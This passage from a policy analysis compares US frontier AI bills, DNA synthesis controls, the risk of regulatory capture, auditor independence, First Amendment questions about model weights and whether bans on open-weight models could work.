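Controls on DNA synthesis would require suppliers to check both the sequence and the customer, without restricting access to models. These controls are most useful when the break-even test would otherwise favour a long restriction on models. But a customer can look for a supplier that doesn't check, or buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory, so the rules would have to cover every supplier and the machines. Screening also has fixed costs, which could drive out small suppliers unless there is a shared screening service.

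Cyberattacks have no comparable checkpoint because attackers do not need to order anything from a laboratory supplier. Chips are a physical checkpoint for AI in general, but controlling them restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to announcements carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, and a discussion draft followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department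 and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough? | Mainly developers, since there are no binding federal safety standards | The government, which must approve each release | The government, through binding standards |
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
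| What can the government block? | In the July version, a developer's activity when catastrophe is imminent | Any advanced model without approval | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous, with emergency orders for immediate threats |
| Who escapes the main duties? | Smaller developers, which have fewer duties in the July version | Developers of less advanced models | Developers below the frontier |

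FRONTIER is the least burdensome for newcomers. Representative Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored the July version, said it would focus on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers' main duties would be to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report serious incidents, according to Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the July bill required a public register of large frontier developers and disclosure of who owns them. That would make it easier to see whether the industry was concentrating.

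The July penalties were less favourable to small companies. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million a day for each violation. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost a developer up to $365 million, which is 0.7% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and more than three times the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A maximum set as a percentage of revenue would treat them more equally.

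MONITOR would put something like the current informal practice of government approval into law. Developers could rely on a statute more than on a letter like Lutnick's. But a newcomer would have to wait for approval before earning anything from its model, while an incumbent could keep selling its older models.

SAFE AI would do the most to limit power inside the companies, because evaluators would test models before staff used them as well as before release. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Such a limit would reduce the leading developers' advantage over slower rivals, possibly including Chinese ones, but it would also give officials a great deal of power over the whole industry.

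The proposed legislation's sponsors promise due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That promise is important because the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. At a lag of six months, open-weight models could catch up with the frontier three times before those measures began.

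None of the bills would override stronger state laws. Several regulators are harder for a company or president to control than one, but a start-up would have to follow more than one set of rules.

### Would the industry capture the regulator?

Some sceptics expect regulatory capture, in which any licensing body ends up serving the companies it licenses. Their suspicion is reasonable when incumbents help to write the rules. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. The draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Developers could pay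 their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft reads like a victory for the company's business interests and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic says the draft reflects policies it has advocated since June. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders. If Anthropic's tests of Amazon's report were right, the June order would probably not have met the draft's threshold. But the same threshold could prevent officials from acting on a serious danger they cannot yet prove is imminent.

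Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in September in asking the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also wanted independent monitors inside the companies, and welcomed the biggest companies' requests for regulation. Those requests would worry anyone who believes that large companies capture their regulators.

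Auditors can lose their independence when the companies they audit pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. An AI developer that can choose its auditor has the same leverage, even if no payment depends on the audit's result. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, which would weaken the developers' influence over audits but increase the regulator's.

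The July FRONTIER text dealt with some of this by requiring conflict-of-interest rules for auditors and a yearly report to Congress on their independence from the AI industry. However, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the official who would license auditors was created by a single line in the definitions and would be appointed by the Commerce Secretary. An administration that wanted to pressure a company could therefore have considerable influence over that company's auditors too.

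Auditing may begin before good standards are in place. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation, the evaluation methods needed for such audits do not yet exist. Early auditors will probably have to develop these methods with the few companies that have frontier models, so those companies could shape the tests their future rivals will take.

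### Licences, free speech and bans on weights

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish model weights might amount to licensing speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. It is plausible that weights are speech, because researchers publish them so that others can study and build on their work. It is also plausible that they are not, because people don't read weights the way programmers read source code.

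American courts already have rules for licensing speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required three safeguards:

1. The censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time.
2. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected, instead of leaving the filmmaker to prove that it is harmless.
3. The court must decide promptly.

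The appeals court that sided with Daniel Bernstein in 1999 applied this test to encryption code, so a scheme for restricting model weights that ignored the test could also fail in court. For AI, the test would let officials briefly delay a release while they gathered evidence, which is a sensible compromise when publication is irreversible. The government would have to show its evidence to a judge, giving up some secrecy, and would lose some cases in which the danger was real but hard to prove.

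These protections would apply most naturally to publishing weights. A company that sells access to a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable, would have a weaker claim that an order to stop restricts its speech. The strongest legal protection might therefore go to open-weight release, which is the hardest kind to reverse.

Other sceptics doubt that a ban on open weights would work. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a government could implement one, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own AI. A US law could stop Amazon from publishing its next open-weight model and an American bank from using Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing in China, and the government could not find every copy already on a private computer.

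Rules for hosting companies would be easier to enforce, because most users of the largest models depend on these companies. Hosts could check customers, watch for attacks and close accounts, though none intervened during Epoch AI's Firefox tests. Honest businesses could still buy access to open-weight models under such rules. However, a state or a rich criminal gang could buy its own servers, and hosts in other countries might not cooperate.
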